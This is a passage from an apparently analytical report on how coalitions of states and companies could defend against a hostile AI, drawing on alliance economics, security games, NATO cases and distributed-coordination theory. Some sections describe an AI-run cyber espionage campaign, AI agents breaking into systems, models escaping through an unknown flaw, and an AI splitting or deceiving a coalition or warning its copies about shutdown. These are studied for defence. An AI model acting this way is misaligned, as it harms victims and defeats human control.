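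The rule for granting permission can matter more than how quickly each body decides. Suppose five bodies each have to consider a proposed response and none will refuse. Their decision times are independent and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 hours, so short waits are common but a few are very long. This distribution also means that a body that has been silent for ten hours still needs another 12 on average.

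If each body starts only when the one before it has finished, the average total is 5 × 12 = 60 hours. If all five start at once and any one of them may authorise the response, the first approval arrives after 12/5 = 2.4 hours on average, because five bodies working side by side produce a first answer five times as fast as one. If all five have to approve, the coalition still has to wait for the other four. With four bodies left, the next approval takes 12/4 = 3 hours, and the ones after that take 4, 6 and 12, so the average total is

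2.4 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 27.4 hours.

Waiting for the last body takes 12 of those hours. If only three of the five bodies must approve, the wait is the sum of the first three terms, or 9.4 hours.

| Rule | Average time | Chance of approval within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All five, one after another | 60 hours | 5% |
| All five, at the same time | 27.4 hours | 48% |
| Any three of the five | 9.4 hours | 98% |
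| Any one of the five | 2.4 hours | almost 100% |

The effect of enlarging the coalition depends heavily on the rule. With ten bodies instead of five, approval in sequence takes 120 hours and unanimous approval in parallel about 35, while the wait for any one body to approve falls to 1.2 hours. If one of the original five averages 48 hours and the rest still average 12, unanimous approval in parallel takes about 55 hours, which is twice as long as before and longer than with ten bodies of ordinary speed. The slow member hardly affects the any-one rule, which takes 2.8 hours.

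These figures assume that approval times vary and that the bodies decide independently. If every body took exactly 12 hours, unanimous approval in parallel would also take 12 hours, and so would approval by any one of them. The any-one rule is fast only because some bodies happen to be quicker than others on a given day. Independence is also doubtful, because officials often wait to see what a larger ally does, and approvals that are parallel on paper then happen in sequence. The any-one rule also has the drawback that Sah and Stiglitz identified, since it lets through every false alarm that any one member believes.

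### Hierarchies and peers in the laboratory

Military researchers have tested whether groups work faster without a chain of command. Many of them used ELICIT (Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing and Trust), an online game from the US Defense Department's command-and-control research programme. In the standard version, 17 players try to work out who will carry out a fictitious terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when the attack will happen. The game contains 68 short facts, some of them useless. Each player receives only four, two at the start, one after five minutes and one after ten, so nobody can solve the puzzle alone.

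In the hierarchical version, one player coordinates and the others form four teams of four. Each team has a leader and one of the four questions to answer. Team members can use only their own team's shared web page, and only the coordinator sees all four pages. In the peer-to-peer version, which the researchers call an "edge" organisation, there are no leaders and every player can read and post everywhere. The 17 peers have 136 possible one-to-one channels, while the hierarchy needs only 28. Six of these are inside each team, and one connects each leader to the coordinator. The researchers compare how soon the players identify the attack and how many of their answers are right.

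Advocates of edge organisations expected them to outperform hierarchies, because facts would not have to travel up one branch and down another. The early experiments gave mixed results. Powley and Nissen, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, varied trust among the players as well as the form of organisation, and their results were also mixed. In data from several countries, edge and hierarchical groups worked in broadly similar ways. The puzzle has a single correct answer and a fixed supply of facts, which may leave too little room for the form of organisation to matter.

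The game probably understates the difficulty for a real coalition. All 17 players want the same answer, no employer forbids them to share facts, and nobody plants false ones. The players also don't need permission to respond once the group has the answer, so the experiments concern sharing and orientation and have little bearing on authorisation.

A NATO research group turned the same ideas into a five-level scale in 2010. The group worked on it for about three years, according to the International C2 Institute's *Codes of Best Practice*, and meant it partly for coalitions that form at short notice. At the lowest level, "conflicted", each organisation commands its own people and makes no joint arrangements, so they may get in each other's way. At the second, "de-conflicted", they divide up the work by area, time or function to keep apart. "Coordinated" organisations share an aim and link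 their plans, and "collaborative" ones make a single plan and pool much of their information. At the highest level, "edge", well-informed units adjust to one another without waiting for instructions.

The levels differ in who may decide, who talks to whom, and who has which information. Later NATO work concluded that the highest level is sometimes the wrong choice, because relief agencies and partners from outside the alliance often can't or won't work that way. The researchers therefore redefined "maturity" as the ability to recognise which approach a situation calls for and switch to it. Two power companies that keep to their own networks may need only de-conflicted arrangements on most days, but if one attacker enters both networks through a shared supplier, they have to move up the scale within hours. The scale does not estimate how long such a switch takes.

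### Kosovo and Afghanistan

NATO's air campaign over Kosovo is the best-known case of allies approving military action item by item. From 24 March to 10 June 1999, NATO's 19 members bombed Yugoslav forces and infrastructure to make Yugoslavia withdraw its troops from the province. On paper, NATO had *unity of command*, meaning that all forces answered to one commander, the American general Wesley Clark. In practice, the member governments decided by consensus which kinds of target he could attack, and sensitive targets also needed individual approval from national governments, chiefly those of the United States, Britain and France. France resisted attacks on bridges in Belgrade, for example. The American air commander, Michael Short, complained that governments sometimes objected to a target when the aircraft were already on their way. The United States also planned its stealth aircraft missions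 separately and kept most allies out of that planning, so the alliance worked with two sets of orders.

All this checking did not prevent the campaign's worst targeting error. On 7 May, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the CIA had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency, and killed three people. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that the reviews had failed because the databases officials consulted still listed the embassy at its old address. The checks took time but added little protection because their errors were not independent. NATO then avoided targets in central Belgrade for about two weeks.

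The campaign lasted 78 days, though many of its planners had expected it to last only a few. It is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to coordination. The governments were slow partly because they disagreed about what kind of war to fight, and a faster procedure might have driven some of them out of the alliance. Yugoslavia also had no way of defeating NATO in the meantime. The delay harmed the hundreds of thousands of Kosovo Albanians whom Yugoslav and Serbian forces expelled during the bombing.

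Governments that sent troops to the NATO-led force in Afghanistan set most of their limits in advance. The political scientists Stephen Saideman and David Auerswald studied these limits, known as "caveats". Germany kept most of its soldiers in the relatively quiet north, and several countries ruled out offensive operations. Some officers had to telephone their capital before agreeing to an unusual request. Each contingent also had a senior national officer who could refuse an order from the NATO commander, which the soldiers called playing a "red card".

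Saideman and Auerswald traced these differences largely to domestic politics. Where several parties governed together, all of them had to accept a deployment, and the restrictions tended to be tight. Where one president or prime minister controlled the decision, much depended on that person's experience and on whether they cared more about results or about avoiding incidents. A coalition of states may therefore include governments that are themselves coalitions, in which each party can veto a decision. In the approval example, the ministry that averages 48 hours may be slow because three parties share the cabinet.

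Kosovo and Afghanistan illustrate two kinds of coordination overhead. Approving targets one by one, as in Kosovo, lengthens decision time. A known caveat, as in Afghanistan, need not, because the commander can plan around it, but it reduces c, the usable share of the coalition's strength. A German battalion that has to stay in the north, for example, is of little help in the south. The telephone calls home both lengthen decision time and reduce c. Governments can set permissions in advance as well as prohibitions, by pre-delegating authority to commanders.

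### Officials in a simulated AI crisis

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports how officials dealt with a crisis closer to the one at issue here. RAND Europe, a research institute, developed three exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila, and ran one each with German, Dutch and French policymakers. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played the members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone could download and run. The government then lost the influence it had in the first round, because pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer removed the capability from circulation.

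The officials had no agreed threshold for calling a series of AI-enabled attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. In Boyd's terms, they were stuck at orientation. They also had no overview of how exposed their critical infrastructure was, and could not decide what to protect first. They depended on the developer to assess the model, but the developer had reasons to play down the danger. The government had reasons not to offend the developer, and acting against the company meant admitting that the state had backed the wrong product.

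International cooperation was slower still. The models and attacks crossed borders, but Shamir and colleagues found that negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. The officials also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. A small group can share intelligence quickly, but it leaves out countries that the same attackers may be using or attacking.

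The published findings do not include times in hours, and a table-top exercise compresses or skips many of the delays in a real ministry. The attackers were human criminals misusing an AI, and the organisers wrote their moves in advance. Still, in each exercise, officials playing a single government lost time debating how to define a crisis, before any foreign government had to agree. If ten cabinets each held that debate before they began to negotiate, even a fast alliance procedure would start late. Participants in RAND's separate Robot Insurgency exercises also wanted faster attribution.

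### How fast recent attacks moved

The evidence on attackers is firmer, because computers record the time of almost everything. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In September 2025, the group used Anthropic's model, Claude, against about thirty companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. At its busiest, it made thousands of requests, often several a second.

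This attacker also needed approvals. A person chose the targets and gave permission at important points, such as the move from exploring a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimates that each campaign involved perhaps four to six such decisions. In one of the two examples the company published, the AI worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the AI worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. Six approvals of twenty minutes each would take two hours, compared with 27 hours for the five bodies that have to agree. Errors also slowed this attacker, because the AI sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work or secrets that were already public, and somebody had to check its results.

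Anthropic took ten days to map the full extent of the operation. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, which it could do without anyone's consent because it owned the service. It also warned the victims and worked with the authorities as it investigated. It therefore decided in much less than ten days, at least on the measures within its own control.

The agents in the Hugging Face case didn't need anyone to approve their steps. Forlini reports that they took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. That is an average of two to four actions a minute, depending on whether the count starts on 9 or 11 July. A human team could keep up that pace for an hour or so, but the agents kept it up through a weekend, and each time one approach failed they soon tried another.

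Other figures come from security companies, which see many intrusions but also sell protection against them. CrowdStrike (2026) measured "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and first move to another part of the victim's network. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. In one case, the intruder began copying data out within four minutes. If the five bodies in the approval example had learned of an intrusion the moment it began, the chance that at least one would approve a response within 29 minutes would be about 18 per cent.

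A later CrowdStrike report, covering January to June 2026, looks at software flaws for which someone had published a working demonstration of an attack. CrowdStrike found that 88 per cent of the exploitation it observed of these flaws took place within 48 hours of that publication. It says this trend began before the most capable AI models appeared, but expects them to shorten the interval further.

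*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Many criminal groups specialise in getting into networks and hand over their access to others, who then extort money. The median time between the first access and this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in, so the two have settled the terms beforehand. By preparing, these separate organisations reduced their coordination overhead almost to nothing, despite having separate interests. Kutscher does not attribute the change to AI, and writes that 2025 was not the year in which breaches became the direct result of AI.

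In the same investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent a year earlier, and in the rest they learned of the intrusion from somebody else. If an intruder has been inside for two weeks before anyone notices, shortening a coalition's authorisation time from 27 hours to 2.4 saves about one day in fifteen. The same reduction helps far more against an attack that everybody can see from the first minute, such as one that shuts down power stations.

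These figures show that AI-run and ordinary criminal attacks can complete their early steps before a committee has met. They don't show how soon a hostile AI could gain a decisive advantage, leaving a whole coalition unable to recover. That would take many more steps, some of them probably outside computer networks.

### Defences that do not have to win a race

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks the comparison of speeds is largely irrelevant. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026), he argues that attacks have been automatic for decades and that AI companies and security vendors present this as a new emergency. The Morris worm of 1988 infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every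 vulnerable system within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of computers in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting.

Hutchins therefore argues that defenders should rely on measures already in place when an attack arrives, rather than try to react faster than the attack. Such measures work equally well against fast and slow attackers. A computer without the flaw that a worm exploits is safe from that worm, however quickly the worm reaches it. None of these measures is especially new, and none requires AI. Drexler's prepared world rests on the same principle. If that principle holds, long decision times matter much less, because the coalition has made the important decisions before the attack.

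The historical part of this argument is sound, but the worms Hutchins lists could not adapt as recent AI agents can. Slammer did the same thing on every machine, so one analysis was enough to defend all of them. In Boyd's terms, the worms acted quickly but could not reorient themselves. An AI agent can look for a way around an obstacle. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's investigators concluded that such agents increase the number of paths an attacker can test and the amount of evidence defenders must interpret. Hutchins also wrote in September that most criminals had not yet adopted generative AI. Two months later, the Italian and Swiss authorities warned of campaigns run by AI agents.

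Preparation also has gaps, because owners cannot install a patch that does not exist. OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about, and Kutscher estimates that attackers now begin to exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before the patch is available. Other defences prepared in advance still help, such as dividing a network into sections or limiting what any one password unlocks, so that an unknown flaw in one program does not give access to everything.

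The old worms also show how hard it is to get many owners to prepare. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited six months before the worm appeared, and one for WannaCry's main flaw about two months before. WannaCry still reached millions of computers. Hutchins stopped its ransomware within hours by registering an internet address that the program checked before it encrypted anything, and he needed no permission from any agency, company or government. Installing the patches would have prevented far more of the damage, but each owner had to decide separately to do so, and a great many had not.

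## Why members of a coalition under-invest and share too little

Patches existed before Slammer and WannaCry appeared, so a lack of information doesn't explain why so many machines were still vulnerable. An owner who put off patching saved some work and bore only part of the harm when a worm spread from that machine to other people's. Members of a coalition face a similar choice. Even if they talk freely, believe one another and have plenty of time, each bears the full burden of its own effort and gets only part of the benefit, so each tends to do less than they would all want.

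### Why the largest ally pays most

Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied this reasoning to military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They treated an alliance's defence as a public good. If the alliance deters an attack, every member benefits, including those that paid little. Each member takes the others' spending as given and stops spending when another dollar would buy protection worth less than a dollar to that member alone.

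Suppose two allies spend a total of X on defence. The large ally expects to lose 100/(1+X) and the small one 25/(1+X), so each extra unit of spending reduces losses by less than the one before. Each ally would stop spending when one more unit would reduce its own losses by just one unit. On its own, the small ally would stop at 4 units and the large ally at 9. If the large ally spends 9, another unit would save the small ally only 0.25, so the small ally spends nothing. The large ally pays for all the defence, though a fifth of the benefit goes to its partner, and the total is still below the 10.2 units that would minimise the sum of their losses and spending. The result would be the same even if both allies knew all these figures.

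In Olson and Zeckhauser's fuller model, small members usually spend something, but a smaller share of their income than large members do. This broadly held in NATO in 1964, when larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their national product on defence. The United States spent about 9 per cent and Luxembourg less than 2. Portugal was an exception because it was fighting to keep its African colonies, and much of its military spending went towards a benefit its allies didn't share.

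Later tests gave the theory less support. Todd Sandler and John Forbes found in 1980 that the link between size and burden had weakened after the late 1960s, when NATO began to rely less on American nuclear weapons and more on conventional forces. A tank division on a country's border protects that country more than its allies, so that country has a reason to pay for it. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer (2015) studied how allies responded to changes in American and Soviet spending during the Cold War. They found that most of the smaller allies free-rode, but the smallest did so no more than the others.

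The original pattern reverses at the top in NATO's estimates for 2025. The United States spent about 3.2 per cent of its output on defence. Poland, at about 4.5 per cent, and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, spent a larger share. Such comparisons are rough, because the United States also pays for forces in the Pacific and some allies spend more because they fear the others will abandon them.

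The NATO evidence suggests that members readily pay for their own protection but underinvest in protection that everyone shares. A hospital, for example, has good reason to back up its own records, but less reason to spend a week writing up an intrusion so that a power company can recognise the next one.

### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, protection depends on the sum of the members' contributions. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that some kinds of protection depend instead on the lowest contribution or the highest. He imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds the stretch of dike along their own shore, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. When several missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit is enough, so only the best shot counts.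 Hal Varian applied the same distinction to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004).

*Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) covers a case in which everyone's safety depends on total effort and the members are equally exposed, but some can provide security more cheaply than others. Only the cheapest provider buys any security, and it considers only its own losses when deciding how much to buy. Suppose there are 25 members, each with an expected loss of 100/(1+X), where X is the total number of units of security bought, and the cheapest provider pays 1 per unit. It buys 9 units, which leaves each member with an expected loss of 10. A single owner of all 25 would buy 49 units and reduce the loss per member to 2. Losses and spending add up to 259 for the coalition and 99 for the single owner.

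Economists call the ratio between these two costs, here about 2.6, the price of anarchy. The ratio rises as the coalition grows. With 100 members, the cheapest provider would still buy 9 units, while a single owner would buy 99.

Members could pay the cheapest provider to buy more security, but each has a reason to leave the payment to the others. In the example with 25 members, buying 49 units would raise the provider's costs from 19 to 51, so 32 units of compensation would be enough, and the other 24 members would save 192 between them. If they shared the compensation equally, each would pay 1.33. A member that stayed out would save its 1.33, while its expected loss would rise only from 2 to 2.04, because the others would still buy nearly as much security. Naghizadeh and Liu design a system of taxes and payments that leads to the ideal spending if everyone takes part, but show that a member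 may be better off staying out. Nobody can make governments join such a scheme, although a government can make its own companies join.

Best-effort defence gives members a reason to wait. If one laboratory works out how an attacker's code operates and publishes the result, the rest don't have to repeat the work. Suppose the analysis takes a member effort worth a quarter of the result's value to it, and all the members decide at once without agreeing who should go first. In the standard solution, each member is indifferent between volunteering and waiting, which requires a 25 per cent chance that none of the others volunteers. The work then goes undone 6 per cent of the time with two members and 24 per cent of the time with fifty. Talking helps a good deal, because the members can choose who does the job. Rivals sometimes share such work without payment, as those in the coalition against the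 Conficker worm did.

In *weakest-link defence*, the protection of all depends on the least protected member. Suppose fifty bodies share a network and each blocks an intrusion with probability 0.98. If the attacker tries all fifty and their failures are independent, it gets into at least one with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.64. Reducing this to 0.05 would require each body to let through one attempt in a thousand instead of one in fifty. If 49 of them managed that and the last blocked only 90 per cent of attempts, the attacker would still get in somewhere 14 per cent of the time, mostly through that one body.

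The result depends heavily on members failing independently. If all fifty run the same software and always fail together, the probability of a breach is only 0.02, but a breach then lets the attacker into all of them. The calculation also counts any single breach as a failure, which is reasonable if an intruder can move easily from one member's network to the next, but too pessimistic if it can't.

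Free-riding is less tempting when everyone's protection depends on the weakest member, because a member that lets its defences fall below the others' reduces its own protection too. But no member gains from exceeding the lowest level of defence in the group, so the member that values protection least, or finds it most expensive, sets the level for everyone. The stronger members therefore have a selfish reason to pay for the weakest one's defences.

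Members also have to trust one another to make the effort. In experiments that John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published in 1990, groups of 14 to 16 students chose effort levels from 1 to 7. Everyone earned the most if they all chose 7, but a student who chose a high number lost money if anyone else chose a low one. Within a few rounds, the lowest choice in every group was 1. Most pairs who played together repeatedly reached 7. The students couldn't talk to each other, and the large groups might have done better if they could have made promises.

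Defending a widely used program involves all of these problems. One good researcher can find a flaw for everyone. Monitoring for attacks that exploit it improves as more members contribute observations. But each machine's owner has to install the patch, and on a shared network one careless owner can expose the rest. A large state or company willing to pay more than its share can do much of the research and monitoring alone, but it can't install the patch on machines it doesn't own.

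### When protection diverts the attacker

*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) models several defenders facing one attacker, which observes how well each target is protected and strikes the one it expects to gain the most from. One member's security protects neighbours to whom an intrusion might have spread, but it also diverts the attacker to someone else. Members spend too little if they ignore the benefit to neighbours, and too much if they ignore the harm from diversion.

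In the simplest version, each defender has one target, an intrusion can't spread, and the attacker strikes only once. Suppose there are fifty targets worth 10 units each, and full protection costs 1 unit per target. With no protection, the defenders would lose 10 units in total, because the attacker hits only one target. But each defender wants to be slightly safer than the others, so they keep adding protection until all fifty targets are fully protected. This costs them 50 units, five times what they would have lost in the attack. The ratio of spending to loss grows without limit as more defenders join. Lou and colleagues show that it stays below a fixed bound if even a target that escapes attack costs its owner something.

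They then allowed intrusions to spread. In simulations, they placed 64 targets on artificial networks, divided the targets among one to 64 defenders, and estimated how much protection each defender would choose. If intrusions rarely spread, dividing the targets made little difference until there were many defenders. The outcome then worsened sharply, mainly because the defenders spent too much.

When intrusions spread easily, the harm from decentralisation rose and then fell as the number of defenders grew. With a moderate number of defenders, spending was far too low. In the cases with four defenders, the targets most worth protecting lay near the boundaries between owners, and it wasn't worthwhile for a defender to protect its own share of them if the others left theirs exposed. With a separate defender for each of the 64 targets, the outcome was close to the best possible.

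The probable reason is that two mistakes offset each other. An owner of several targets gains little by diverting an attacker from one to another, but an owner of a single target always gains when the attacker goes elsewhere. Single-target owners therefore spend more on security, which makes up for their disregard of harm that might spread to others. If the result carried over to real coalitions, merging fifty companies into four blocs could leave them less secure.

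This may not carry over, though. On parts of three real power networks, Lou and colleagues found that divided ownership did nearly as well as a single owner at most levels of division, and that when there were very many owners, the main mistake was overspending. The model also allows the attacker only one strike. If an attacker can hit a hundred companies at once, as one criminal's agents already have, one company's better defences don't divert it to the others. Members would then have less reason to outdo their neighbours, but they would still neglect harm that could spread to other members. The model therefore probably overstates how well separate defenders would do against a single AI attacker.

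*Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (Janus, Skomra and Dziubiński, 2018) models a coalition in which some members secretly work for the attacker. In the model, each member chooses its own protection, but a designer who decides which members are connected can still bring a large group close to the ideal outcome by connecting the other members through a small protected core. This works only if someone can redraw the connections between independent organisations, and the model assumes that genuine protection never fails.

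Defenders with identical goals can also lose protection by deciding separately. Albert Jiang and colleagues measured this loss in *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games* (2013), using the port of Boston as one example. Suppose two patrol boats guard three piers, and the attacker knows how often each pier has a boat but not where the boats are today. If the crews plan together, they can pick one pier at random each day to leave empty, so each pier has a boat two thirds of the time. If the crews must choose independently, both boats sometimes end up at the same pier. At best, they can then cover each pier about 62 per cent of the time, which raises the attacker's chance of success from 33 to 38 per cent.

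Jiang and colleagues proved that such losses can be extremely large in the worst case. In their simulations the losses were smaller but still significant. A shared schedule would help these crews, but better incentives wouldn't, because the crews already want the same thing. A shared plan wouldn't be enough for the landowners on Hirshleifer's island, because one of them might still refuse to pay for the dike.

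### What organisations share in practice

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free and voluntary service that lets agencies, companies and foreign partners exchange technical signs of an attack in a form that computers can read. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), gives these counts over several years of participants and of the indicators and defensive measures they shared.

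| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Membership fell by about two thirds and has barely recovered. The volume of sharing collapsed and then recovered, in both cases largely because of a single contributor. In 2022 a federal agency that had been sharing about nine million items stopped because of security concerns that The Record describes as unspecified. In March 2024 a commercial security platform joined and began sharing its customers' data. That year it supplied 89 per cent of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of those in the collection for federal agencies.

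A few large contributors thus carry most of the burden, much as Olson and Zeckhauser would have predicted. But free-riding is a poor explanation for the fall in membership, because the service is free and members can receive indicators without supplying any, so a free-rider would stay. Organisations that left probably found the information wasn't worth the trouble of handling. An earlier review, DHS OIG (2022), found limited progress on the quality of the information even while membership was growing. Weak incentives may also have contributed to that limited progress, since a company that adds the details that make an indicator useful mainly helps others.

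Poor administration is also part of the explanation. The inspectors found that CISA had done too little to recruit and keep members. The participants they interviewed called the service useful, but only ten of the 135 approached gave feedback, all of them private organisations.

The programme's decline doesn't prove that organisations share less overall, because they can also share through other channels. In IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), inspectors general from several departments concluded that sharing had improved during 2023 and 2024. Agencies also used email, written reports, meetings and a system for top-secret material. The Department of Commerce, however, shared indicators only when it had to. It was evidently able to share, so its incentives may have been weak.

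### The legal risk of sharing

A company that reports an attack may fear a lawsuit, or worry that regulators will treat an exchange with competitors as collusion. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces this risk. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a threat with the federal government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

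Congress has let these protections lapse twice, for six weeks from 1 October 2025 and for a few days from 31 January 2026. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the protections until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The House has included such an extension in its defence bill. In the Senate, committee chairman Rand Paul is blocking any long renewal that doesn't also address a separate issue, by forbidding federal officials to press social media companies to restrict speech.

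The lapses gave some indication of how much legal risk discourages sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange intelligence, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or from sharing more. This is one person's impression, and companies that were already sharing may have expected Congress to restore the protections, but it suggests that legal protection matters more to organisations deciding whether to join than to those already taking part.

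Legal risk may deter sharing more strongly when the information concerns AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported in November 2026 that experts saw uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. The Act predates generative AI, and the experts thought this made AI-specific threats harder to report. This is evidence that companies have a weak incentive to share, but it comes from expert opinion rather than measured behaviour.

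Daniel also said that cuts in staff and money had reduced the capacity of two federal agencies. CISA was sending out fewer alerts, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had begun to add explanatory detail to only some newly reported software flaws. Even a company that wanted to cooperate fully would receive less help from these agencies than before.

### An open letter and the work of repair

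On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies and organisations published an open letter on defence against AI-enabled attacks. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as banks and security firms (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). The full text, in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, urges every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, security companies to share intelligence and tested procedures, governments to fund essential services that lack staff or money, and AI companies to provide "significant funding", training and access to their models.

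The letter doesn't commit any signatory to a sum, a deadline or a number of organisations to help. A company can sign it at almost no cost and do nothing, so the signatures are weak evidence of what each company will pay. They aren't proof that the signatories under-invest either, since some may already spend heavily. A week later, when more than 150 organisations supported the letter, OpenAI announced its own programme, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders.

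The letter asks richer organisations to support hospitals, water utilities and local governments, whose security teams it describes as under-resourced. Under weakest-link models, these are the members most in need of help. Their problem is capacity, since a small water utility may badly want better security but have nobody to install it. Richer organisations have a selfish reason to help if an intruder could reach them through the utility, but each would also benefit if another company paid.

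Capacity can also limit repairs. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its AI models to find flaws in widely used software. One company with a capable model can do this for everyone, which makes discovery a best-effort task. But repairing each flaw requires someone who knows the program well enough to change it without breaking anything else. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and one who receives dozens of reports may be unable to keep up, however much they care about security.

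When maintainers are short of time, it may be partly because the companies that use their software have little incentive to pay them. Each company would benefit if someone paid the maintainers, but each can leave the others to do it. More reports of flaws from AI systems would add to the maintainers' work, whereas money or AI help with repairs could help them keep up.

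## How an attacker can deceive a coalition or split it

Members who spend and share too little weaken a coalition before anyone attacks it. A hostile AI could weaken it further by interfering with the members' messages, taking over some of their computers, or offering some of them a separate peace. Computer scientists have proved what a group can and can't achieve when messages get lost or members lie. The evidence on separate peaces comes from diplomatic history and is much less exact.

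### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

The computer scientist Jim Gray described the basic difficulty in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy in the valley. If both attack at the same time they win, but if only one attacks it loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and might get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is certain that the other will too.

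Suppose General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack yet. B sends a confirmation. If it arrives, A knows that B has the plan, but B can't tell whether it arrived and knows that A won't attack without it. A would then have to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that no number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack, even if every message arrives. If five delivered messages were enough, the general who sent the fifth would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general would have to attack even if it hadn't, so four messages would have been enough. The same argument removes the fourth message and eventually all of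 them, so the generals would attack without having communicated at all, which is impossible because they began without a plan.

The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge, and a guaranteed simultaneous attack requires every level. Even a perfectly reliable messenger doesn't solve the problem if the travel time is uncertain. If a message arrives either immediately or a second later, each further level of "I know that you know" takes another second, so the generals never reach common knowledge.

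A public announcement can help even if it tells nobody anything new. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. In a version with two muddy children, each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Each then realises that the other must also be looking at a muddy face, and when the father asks again, both say yes. If he had told them privately, neither could have worked it out. Ten agencies that have each noticed an attack, but don't know whether the others have, are in a similar position, and an attacker would prefer that they not find out.

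Real organisations coordinate routinely, because few tasks require everyone to act at exactly the same instant. If messages always arrive within a known period, members can act within that period of one another. The generals could also accept a small risk, with A sending three messengers and attacking at dawn regardless. If each messenger independently gets through with probability 0.9, the chance that none reaches B is one in a thousand.

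But these solutions work less well against an opponent who interferes with the messages. Three messengers are unlikely to all get lost by chance, but an enemy who controls the only road can stop all three. An attacker inside the telephone network could delay only the calls that a joint action depends on.

The problem matters only for actions that go badly if one member acts alone. Installing patches isn't such an action, but shutting down copies of an AI in several countries may be, since the first shutdown could warn the copies still running. Governments could agree beforehand to disconnect the copies at noon on a certain day, so they would need no messages at the time. But by the same theorem, they could not then call off the plan over an unreliable channel and be certain that everyone had abandoned it.

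### When some members are under the attacker's control

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) assumes that some generals are traitors who may tell different colleagues different things. Every message arrives, the recipient knows who sent it, and a missing message can be detected, whereas in the two generals problem the generals are honest and their messenger is unreliable. An attacker who controls an agency's computers could likewise send conflicting messages to other members of the coalition without the agency's staff knowing.

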